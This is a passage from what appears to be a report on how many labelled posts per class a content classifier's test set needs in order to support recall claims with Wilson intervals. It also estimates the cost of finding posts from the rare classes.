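|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 220, replacing posts from larger classes | 600 | 30 of 30 | 40% |
| 40 | 360 | 960 | 39 of 40 | 66% |
| 63 | 774 | 1,374 | 59 of 63 | 96% |

Dividing the 600 posts equally requires the fewest posts, but most classes with 97% recall would fail, and the two largest classes could no longer support the claim of recall above 90%. A minimum of 63 posts per class would preserve that claim for those two classes, although the stricter correction would require 117 correct answers instead of 116. Sixty-three posts would also put the lower Wilson limit within 10 points of a 90% score. A team that wants usable claims for every class should therefore plan for 1,374 posts, more than twice the present number.

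Finding the additional posts will probably cost more than testing on them. The eight smallest classes each make up 1.7% of the platform's posts, and each needs 53 more. On average, annotators would have to screen about 3,200 random posts to find 53 in one class. To be 95% sure of finding enough in all eight, they would have to screen about 4,400. If that is too expensive, the team can limit the claim to the few rare classes where mistakes do the most harm, and keep publishing only the number correct and the interval for the others.
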